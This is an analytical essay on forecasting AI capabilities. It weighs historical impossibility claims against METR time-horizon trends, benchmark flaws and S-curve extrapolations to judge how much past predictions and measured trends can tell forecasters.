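In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb declined to say whether flying machines were possible but explained why he expected little from them. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must support twice the weight. Thinner parts would be lighter but weaker. Newcomb concluded that a machine able to carry one person would require "some new metal or some new force", and that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

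The geometry is correct, but a wing's lift grows with the square of its speed. The larger machine can therefore support itself by flying about 41% faster, since 1.41² is about 2. This takes about 41% more engine power per kilogram, which petrol engines soon provided. An inventor can also change the design while enlarging it. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of Newcomb's next article on the subject, gives the rule about weight on the condition that the model stays the same.

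That article appeared on 22 October 1903. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, Newcomb asked whether flight might belong to the "great class of problems with which men can never cope", but added that past experience didn't make this a necessary conclusion. He was wrong, though, that carrying a person would take a new metal or force. Eight weeks later, the Wright brothers flew in a machine of wood and cloth with a small petrol engine.

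Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a narrower claim about atomic power than the one he is remembered for. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The report in The Times, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes, shows that he was discussing "these processes", meaning the bombardment of nuclei with protons from an accelerator. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus released tens of times its own energy, but so few protons hit one that the process used far more energy than it yielded. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in Nature, the neutron was certain to prove "a very powerful weapon of research". Within two days the restriction to protons had disappeared from a wire story, which ran in New Zealand as the Ashburton Guardian's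 *Splitting the Atom* (1933) and applied "moonshine" to any hope of getting energy from splitting atoms.

Rutherford was right about accelerated protons, which nobody uses to generate power. But neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and a nucleus that absorbs one neutron and releases two or three can keep a chain reaction going. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in The Times the next day and thought of this. The first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, argues that Rutherford had seen the possibility and deliberately played it down because he feared a new weapon, in which case the famous remark isn't evidence of what he believed.

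### Originality and chess

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But she also thought that people could run it on an arbitrary formula and get numerical results that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

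When Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, she meant one machine, with room for about a thousand numbers, and she was surely right about it in practice. Others later extended her claim to all computers. Turing pointed out in 1950 that the engine's design was general enough to imitate any digital computer, given enough speed and memory, so if any computer can originate something, the engine could too in principle. The AI-generated mathematics of 2026 refutes the broad claim, unless its defenders define "originate" so that no idea from a machine could count.

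The clearest failures were claims about chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two. He argued that significant progress in the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example. He considered high-level chess beyond digital computers because he thought strong players sense which part of the board matters instead of searching through moves.

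In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and retellings often present this game as refuting him. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur and had written that, as of 1965, no program could beat an amateur. One lost game doesn't refute a claim about champions. IBM's Deep Blue refuted that claim in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on digital hardware and mainly by searching through moves.

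The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a different mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, because a program that strong would have general intelligence and might get bored with chess. Kasparov reasoned similarly in 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors. He said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays, and that this was impossible. Deep Blue later beat him, though it could only play chess.

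MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007) discusses whether the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov taught people that machines could think or that chess was less deep than they had supposed. Hofstadter had already decided that chess was less deep in 1996, when Deep Blue first won a game against Kasparov, and he continued to doubt that machines would soon rival people in richer pursuits such as composing music. By 2023 language models had changed his mind about that, and he described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. He had reason to revise his view of chess after the match, but his prediction about chess programs had still failed.

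### Searle on understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined answering written Chinese questions by following an English rulebook for manipulating the characters. His answers might be as good as a native speaker's, although he knew no Chinese and was only matching shapes. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs. No benchmark result can refute this, because Searle already assumed perfect performance.

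In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh try to make such claims testable. They sort AI predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans, and "issues and metastatements", which include claims of impossibility. They also record the method behind each prediction, such as a causal model, an extrapolated trend, a philosophical argument or someone's judgement. To assess a prediction, they reduce it to a statement that could turn out false, look for hidden assumptions and compare it with the available evidence. For example, they reduce Lucas's Gödel argument to the much weaker prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI.

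They agree that Searle's argument sets no limit on performance, but they extract three predictions from the intuitions around it:

- Progress in the philosophy of meaning may help people design better AI.
- AI based on handwritten symbols and rules will not succeed.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than an otherwise equal project that copies only what the mind does.

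In 2014 they judged that the predictions about philosophy and handwritten rules had come true, and that it was too early to judge the one about components. Twelve years later, the prediction about components looks doubtful because the strongest systems run on ordinary chips, though nobody has spent comparable sums on living tissue. The decline of handwritten rules is weak evidence for Searle's argument because the argument covers every program, including the neural networks that replaced those rules.

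Armstrong and colleagues judge Dreyfus more favourably than the computing pioneers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. The pioneers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. Dreyfus had far weaker credentials, but he was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that ambiguity in language would cause great difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues say he erred mostly by pushing his predictions to extremes, as when he wrote that "the boundary may be near". They give no weight to his later claim that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, because they disregard reinterpretations made after the fact. His case suggests that a critic can identify a real obstacle and still be wrong to think it permanent.

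The table scores each claim twice, once as its author made it and once in the broad form people usually repeat. The last column gives the time until somebody refuted the broad form.

| Claim | Ground | As stated | Broad form | Years to refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843: the Analytical Engine cannot originate anything | It only follows orders | Right in practice | Wrong about computers | More than 100 |
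| Newcomb, 1901: a machine that carries a person needs a new metal or force | Weight grows faster than wing area | Wrong | Wrong about flight | 2 |
| Rutherford, 1933: bombarding atoms with protons will not yield power | Too few protons hit a nucleus | Right | Wrong about atomic energy | 9 |
| Dreyfus, 1965: high-level chess needs a different sort of computer | Strong players don't rely on search | Wrong | Wrong about chess | 32 |
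| Hofstadter, 1979: a program that only plays chess will never beat everyone | Top-level chess needs general intelligence | Wrong | Wrong about chess | 18 |
| Searle, 1980: running a program is not enough for understanding | Symbols mean nothing to the program | Untestable by performance | Sets no limit on performance | None |

### Impossibility results that have held

Newcomb compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had already proved impossible. The task is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle in a finite number of steps, using only a straightedge and compass. Starting from a length of 1, these tools can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by repeated addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. For a circle of radius 1, the square's side must be √π. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution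 of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so those operations cannot produce √π. Archimedes had squared the circle two thousand years earlier, but he used a spiral, which the problem does not allow.

Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem has also held, although engineers still prove that particular programs stop. The claim that perpetual motion machines are impossible rests on physics instead of a mathematical proof. Armstrong and colleagues treat the conservation of energy as a very broad prediction that every such machine will fail, and so far every one has.

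Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem on channel capacity is the closest of these results to a forecaster's problem, because it gives a numerical limit that engineers were approaching. The most that a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and random noise power N can carry with arbitrarily few errors is C = B × log2(1 + S/N) bits per second. For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, C is about 29,900 bits per second. Telephone modems went from 300 bits per second in 1962 to 33,600 in 1996, on lines somewhat better than the one in this example. That remained the top speed for lines that were analogue at both ends, so extending the curve would have given the wrong forecast for them. But home internet speeds kept rising, because engineers changed the channel. Modems that received up to 56,000 bits per second soon followed, but they relied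 on a digital connection at the provider's end, which removed a source of noise. Broadband over the same copper wires then used a much wider range of frequencies.

The theorems held because they defined the permitted moves and covered all of them. Newcomb's argument was mathematical too, so mathematics alone doesn't distinguish the results that held from the claims that failed. Newcomb, Dreyfus and Hofstadter each assumed that the only way to do the job was the way they already knew, and somebody found another. Rutherford avoided this mistake by restricting his claim to one process.

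The failed claims also concerned things that people had already partly achieved. Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered models had flown most of a mile by 1896, which makes Newcomb's remark about insects hard to excuse. Programs already played weak chess in 1965, and Rutherford's own colleagues had released small amounts of nuclear energy. By contrast, no perpetual motion machine has ever worked even partially. Still, partial success is not a reliable sign that full success is possible. For centuries, mathematicians drew squares that came closer and closer to matching the area of a given circle, but this work brought them no closer to an exact match. Most AI milestones don't require perfection, however, so they are more like the approximate square than the exact one.

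Experts can also be right about an impossibility before anyone proves it. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining proposals for squaring the circle and for perpetual motion machines. Physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and Lindemann didn't prove that squaring the circle is impossible until 1882. A forecaster therefore can't dismiss an impossibility claim just because it lacks a proof.

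### Why "never" can fail but not succeed

A claim that no machine will ever do something is refuted once a machine does it. Until then it stays open, unless somebody finds a proof. Apart from any proven claims, a list of resolved claims will therefore contain only failures, even if most claims of this kind are correct.

Suppose experts made 100 claims a century ago that machines could never do something, and 60 were true. Engineers have so far refuted 25 of the 40 false ones. A historian who looks only at the resolved cases finds 25 failures and no successes, and may conclude that experts who say "never" are always wrong. But in this example they were right 60% of the time, and 60 of the 75 claims still open (80%) are true.

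A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking about a fixed period. A claim that a machine will never do something implies that it won't do it within ten years, and that prediction can come true. All five testable claims in the table eventually failed in their broad form, but three still held ten years after they were made. Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do, yet anyone who used his argument in 1965 to bet against a computer champion by 1975 would have won. A ten-year bet against neural networks, based on the perceptron theorems, would also have won.

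### Choosing a reference class

Selective memory makes the bias worse. People retell the story of Newcomb's mistake because flying turned out to be important, and they forget sceptics who were right. Newcomb himself gives an example. The US Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and supporters of the idea ridiculed the scientists who correctly called it absurd.

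To turn a record into a probability, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases that the new case supposedly resembles. If s of n past claims survived, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next one will survive as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule initially treats every possible survival rate as equally likely, so it never gives exactly zero or one. The counts in this table are invented, and a claim is classed as surviving if nobody has refuted it.

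| Reference class | Survived | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten famous claims that failed | 0 of 10 | 1/12, or 8% |
| The famous claims and ten proven theorems | 10 of 20 | 11/22, or 50% |
| The famous claims and 30 forgotten ones that nobody has refuted | 30 of 40 | 31/42, or 74% |
| All of these | 40 of 50 | 41/52, or 79% |

The estimate rises from 8% to 79% although nothing about the new claim has changed. The theorems clearly don't belong in the reference class if the new claim depends on an unproven bridge premise. The forgotten claims do belong, but nobody knows how many there are, and some of them will fail later.

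The rule also treats past cases as independent. Dreyfus, Hofstadter and Kasparov were all wrong about chess, but the same Deep Blue match refuted all three, so counting them as three failures exaggerates the evidence. The result also depends on how the claims are worded. The rule gives 3/7, or 43%, for the five testable claims as originally made, counting the two correct ones as survivors. It gives 1/7, or 14%, for the broad forms. For whether the broad claim will survive ten years, it gives 4/7, or 57%, but five cases leave so much uncertainty that the underlying rate could easily be 30% or 80%.

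### Optimists' missed deadlines

People who predicted success have a poor record too. In a 1957 lecture, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He gave the same deadline for a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem, which arguably took almost seventy. The New York Review of Books was unimpressed by Dreyfus's book but conceded that early forecasts about computer chess might have been "wildly overoptimistic".

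Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 23 predictions, one per person, and all but Dreyfus's were too optimistic. The list is a curated set of misses, so it can't show how often optimists are wrong, and it doesn't distinguish near misses from large ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the shortest deadline, predicting in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable cites a later assessment that put the share at around 25–30% at major companies.

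*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the deadlines had already passed, and those failed predictions showed the same pattern. A date about 20 years away is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that few people will remember to check it.

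Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and the 2014 paper repeated this. The finding was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" had passed for a column recording who was an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that publishing the data had made it possible. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, differences appeared:

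| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little. But people who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do, and people who publish a date may be unusually confident. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s is consistent with this. Most of the computer scientists who answered expected human-level AI to take more than 40 years, while published predictions from that period often gave much earlier dates.

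These data have the opposite bias to the record of "never" claims. Until human-level AI arrives, a prediction of its date can only be proved wrong. All 15 resolved predictions were therefore bound to fail, and their failure doesn't show that human-level AI won't arrive. It does show that confident dates deserve wide margins, though forecasters since 2022 have often expected too little progress.

Predictions of many smaller events give a fairer test because some can succeed. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess 172 predictions about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and they couldn't classify the rest. Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific predictions, but recommend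 trusting his model of exponential progress in computing more than his judgement of his own accuracy.

### A starting credence

Forecasters can't take a single base rate for all impossibility claims from the record. Newcomb was right that past wonders don't show that everything is possible. If a theorem actually applies to a milestone, forecasters should put the probability that no machine will reach it close to 1, however many famous experts have been wrong about other things.

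Arguments that AGI is impossible rest on unproven bridge premises, and people are spending heavily to build AGI and have already partly succeeded. In those respects AGI looks more like flight in 1901 than perpetual motion in 1775. As a matter of judgement, a starting credence of about 10% that no machine will ever reach such a milestone seems reasonable, and anything from 5% to 30% is defensible. Laplace's 8% is probably too low because it ignores forgotten sceptics who were right. The 74% figure is too high because many of those sceptics' claims, like the one about rain, concerned projects that had never shown any sign of working.

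The 10% is only the probability that the milestone is permanently out of reach. The chess milestone came 32 years after Dreyfus wrote, and flight came two years after Newcomb wrote, so a forecaster who rejects an impossibility argument still needs other evidence about timing. Claims that set no limit on performance, such as Searle's, should not count toward the 10%, even if the forecaster finds them completely convincing.

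## Capability trends: what they measure and how well they have predicted

Forecasters estimating when AI will reach a milestone usually start from measured capability trends, and they cite METR's time horizon series most. The series shows very fast growth on software tasks that a computer can grade. It is a much less certain guide to the work people are paid to do, and forecasters can't determine from the curve alone how long the growth will continue.

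### How METR computes a time horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most benchmarks give a percentage of questions answered correctly, which cannot rise past 100 and so cannot keep growing exponentially. A time horizon has no ceiling. METR computes it in four steps:

1. It assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
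2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. It runs the AI on each task six times.
4. It fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If p is the AI's probability of success, t the length of the task and h the time horizon, the curve is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. The exponent β, which METR also estimates, determines how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, a probability of 67%, and 1 to 2 on a four-hour task, a probability of 33%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so this AI's 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

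A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success at that length is about even on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who already knew the code would often be quicker, so two hours on METR's scale is closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than an employee's.

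On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, described the new level as about a working week, but 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days.

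METR expanded its task suite early in 2026 because models were solving most of the old tasks. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had usable human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

The same revision showed how much the growth rate depends on which tasks and which years go into the fit.

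| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth a year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

November's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the two lower rows of the table. Two more years of growth at the 2019 rate would extend a 27-hour horizon to about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, while the fastest rate in the table would extend it past 8,000 hours, or four years of work. Both extrapolations use METR's data, and choosing between them requires forecasters to judge whether the faster growth since 2024 will last.

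### Whether equal steps on the plot are equal

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They kept the general form of METR's curve but let the relationship between time and difficulty bend. In their simpler version, the logarithm of an AI's odds of success is α − β × f(log2 t), where α is the AI's ability and f converts human time, t, into difficulty. METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line.

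It was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to straight elsewhere. A 20-minute task is therefore barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than a straight line did, by all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

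Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted α on a suitable scale, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's plot may therefore show general ability at these tasks more accurately than it shows the minutes on its axis. The strongest models passed the flat stretch long ago. But there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take a week or a month, and a straight line fitted to shorter tasks would not show it.

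In March, Cotra described a further problem with long tasks. A month-long project usually splits into parts that several people can work on, unlike the debugging of a single failing test. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handles 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. Even if it worked only partly, measured horizons could rise faster than any past trend suggests, without a matching rise in ability.

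Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and could make the doubling time wrong too.

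An August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so questions such as whether progress is accelerating have no firm answer. This hardly matters for a forecast that METR will measure a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2027, because the forecast uses the same scale as the data. It matters a lot for a forecast that a large company will replace most of its accountants, because a forecaster who extrapolates the curve still has to say how long a horizon a model would need to replace an accountant.

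### Flawed tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 real bugs from open-source software, and an AI solves one if its fix passes a set of automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that could reject a correct fix. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, but the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the total. A perfect programmer who knew nothing about the hidden tests might therefore score only about 84%.

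OpenAI also found contamination. The leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original human repairs, or exact details of the problem descriptions, so they had evidently been trained on some of the material. Nobody knows precisely enough how much faulty tests lower scores, or how much leaked answers raise them, to correct for either effect. Landgrebe and Smith cite problems of this kind in their review of benchmarks.

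Passing the tests is also a lower standard than satisfying the software's maintainers. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. More human feedback might have made some of them acceptable, but reading the benchmark score as the share of finished work overstates that share by about a factor of two.

A constant proportional error does little harm to a trend. If maintainers reject half of the passing repairs every year, the number of acceptable repairs still grows at the same rate as the number that pass. Errors that change over time mislead forecasters. Contamination can easily grow as a benchmark ages, because its problems and their solutions spread across the internet, and the natural way to check for this is to test models on new questions.

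### Fresh problems and paid work

Memory of leaked answers can't explain some recent AI results in maths and physics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and in July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored 100% (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, including several that were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

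The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to testing employment because it uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's, so an AI cannot pass by satisfying a poorly designed automatic test. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

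This is the best single piece of evidence that the rise in benchmark scores reflects a rise in useful ability. It doesn't provide a growth rate to extrapolate, though, because a score that has risen more than 16-fold to 41.3% cannot even triple again. The measured progress also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's table puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, so a forecaster who looked only at those two would have reported about half as much progress.

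Freelance projects come with a written brief, which ordinary jobs often lack. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's November update shows a similar gap. The models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when the result is a matter of judgement or takes months to appear. Models may therefore keep lagging on these harder-to-check tasks for as long as developers train them this way.

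Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's plot imply, and often state outright, that models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tests that claim against data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their internal work. He converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR-style time horizons at 80% success, and gets 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. On internal work, the figure is about 12 minutes at OpenAI (lower by a factor of 133) and about nine minutes at Google (lower by a factor of 177).

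Part of that gap comes from Naam's conversion. His 26.7 hours is for 80% success, while METR's highest measurement eleven weeks later was 27 hours for 50% success, and an AI's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is a quarter as long, as in the worked example above, the comparison with OpenAI falls from 133-fold to about 34-fold. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures. Even a 30-fold gap is large, equal to about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months, if horizons for messy work are growing as fast as horizons for tidy work. According to Naam's evidence, horizons for messy work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

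### The S-curve of February 2026

On 9 February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania posted *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve had an adjustable ceiling, steepness and date, and it implied a plateau in the near future. METR had said that such a curve would put the inflection point, where growth is fastest and the curve has reached half its ceiling, far in the future. Ge and the Bastanis found it in the past, on 6 June 2025.

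Their explanation was that the ability of basic language models had followed one S-curve and was flattening out when developers began training models to reason at length, which started a second. They multiplied the two curves and estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time and still level off after the last one. On this account, exponential growth continues only as long as breakthroughs as large as reasoning keep coming. The two-part model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened afterwards.

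Ge and the Bastanis said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But their single S-curve implied a ceiling. METR had estimated the time horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and that of GPT-5, released that August, at 138. If the curve was halfway up in June, its ceiling was twice its June value, somewhere between three and five hours.

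Models passed that ceiling almost immediately. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public list on 19 December 2025, with an estimate of 289 minutes, just under five hours. On 20 February, eleven days after the paper's date, it added Claude Opus 4.6, the model that surprised Cotra, with an estimate of 12 hours and a confidence interval entirely above five hours. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, at least five times the ceiling. The new task suites explain some of this increase, since the first revision raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but they don't explain most of it. The single S-curve was wrong within two weeks. The two-part model did little better, because it had stayed close to an exponential that the new AI models also exceeded.

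METR's long-run trend had implied a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, which was also too low, but by much less.

The S-curve had looked good partly because it was fitted by minimising the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve predicts two minutes for a model whose true horizon is four, and 150 minutes for one whose true horizon is 170. In minutes, the squared errors are 4 and 400, so the later model counts a hundred times as much. On a logarithmic scale only ratios matter, and the first estimate is wrong by a factor of 2 while the second is wrong by a factor of 1.13. The early model then counts about 30 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and is barely affected by how well the curve describes the first five years.

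METR's confidence intervals suggest that a logarithmic scale suits these data better. The estimate for an early version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 7.5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the revised suite is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Both intervals extend by a factor of about two in each direction, but the GPT-4 interval is about six minutes wide and the Opus interval more than nine hours. Least squares in minutes treats both estimates as equally precise. Ge and the Bastanis acknowledged a related problem, that comparing their curve's error with METR's was unfair because each group had minimised a different quantity.

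None of this disproves their central point that data alone cannot rule out either curve. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. A forecaster who expects a plateau at a particular level needs a reason from outside the data, such as a limit on money, electricity or training data.

### How long a trend is likely to last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers a default for forecasters who have no such reason. He again uses Lindy's Law, this time to estimate how long a trend will last instead of how long the next paradigm will take. He dates the era of ever-larger language models from 2019, seven years ago, so under Lindy's Law the probability that the trend ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

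Seven more years is the median, though he describes it as what to expect "on average". This distribution has no finite mean because very long survivals are too probable. For example, the trend has a 7% chance of lasting another 93 years. A planner who wants a single number can use the median, but the probability for the period that matters is better.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date.

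| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 38% |
| First transformers, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 53% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

These rows describe different trends, so forecasters don't need to choose one as correct. Someone who expects horizons to keep growing at the pace set since 2024 is relying on a two-year-old trend and should give it an even chance of ending within two more years. Its end might mean only a return to slower doubling. Someone who expects only that neural networks will keep improving is relying on a much older trend and can be more confident. It would be a mistake to assume that the growth rate in the last row is as durable as the trend in the first.

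The airspeed record, one of Alexander's examples, shows how a long trend can stop. Between 1945 and 1965 the record for jet aircraft rose from 975 to 3,331 kilometres an hour, doubling about every 11 years. If that trend had continued, a jet would have reached the speed of an orbiting satellite around the year 2000. An SR-71 raised the record to 3,530 in 1976, and nobody has beaten it since. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15, released from a bomber in mid-air, had flown at twice that speed in 1967. But governments and airlines had no use for a faster jet that justified its cost.

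By 1976 powered flight was 73 years old, so the duration rule would have implied less than a 3% chance that the record would stop rising within two years. This test is unfair because the rule looks bad in the final years of any trend that ends. In 1939, after 36 years of progress, the rule would have been almost exactly right, since progress continued for another 37. The details of the flight record are also close to what Ge and the Bastanis describe. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine, each of which improved, reached its limits and was replaced by the next, until no new one arrived.

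Solar power is his example of a trend that continued after forecasters expected it to stop. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed annual installations levelling off at about the current rate, but they rose about 35-fold, from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 in 2024. The agency calls its projections scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts. Like the people who drew the S-curve, it did not strictly predict the levelling off that its charts showed, though readers used the charts as predictions.

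Costs explain much of the difference between the two cases. Each further gain in airspeed cost more and attracted fewer buyers, whereas solar panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, and lower prices brought in new customers. AI currently has features of both. As with solar panels, the price of a given level of ability is falling fast, but advancing the frontier depends on growth in spending that cannot last another decade. A forecaster who wants to improve on the duration rule should study the fall in price and the growth in spending before trying another curve.

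### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. It recruited subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Four of the tournament's questions about AI had resolved by July 2025. Three were about scores on standard benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

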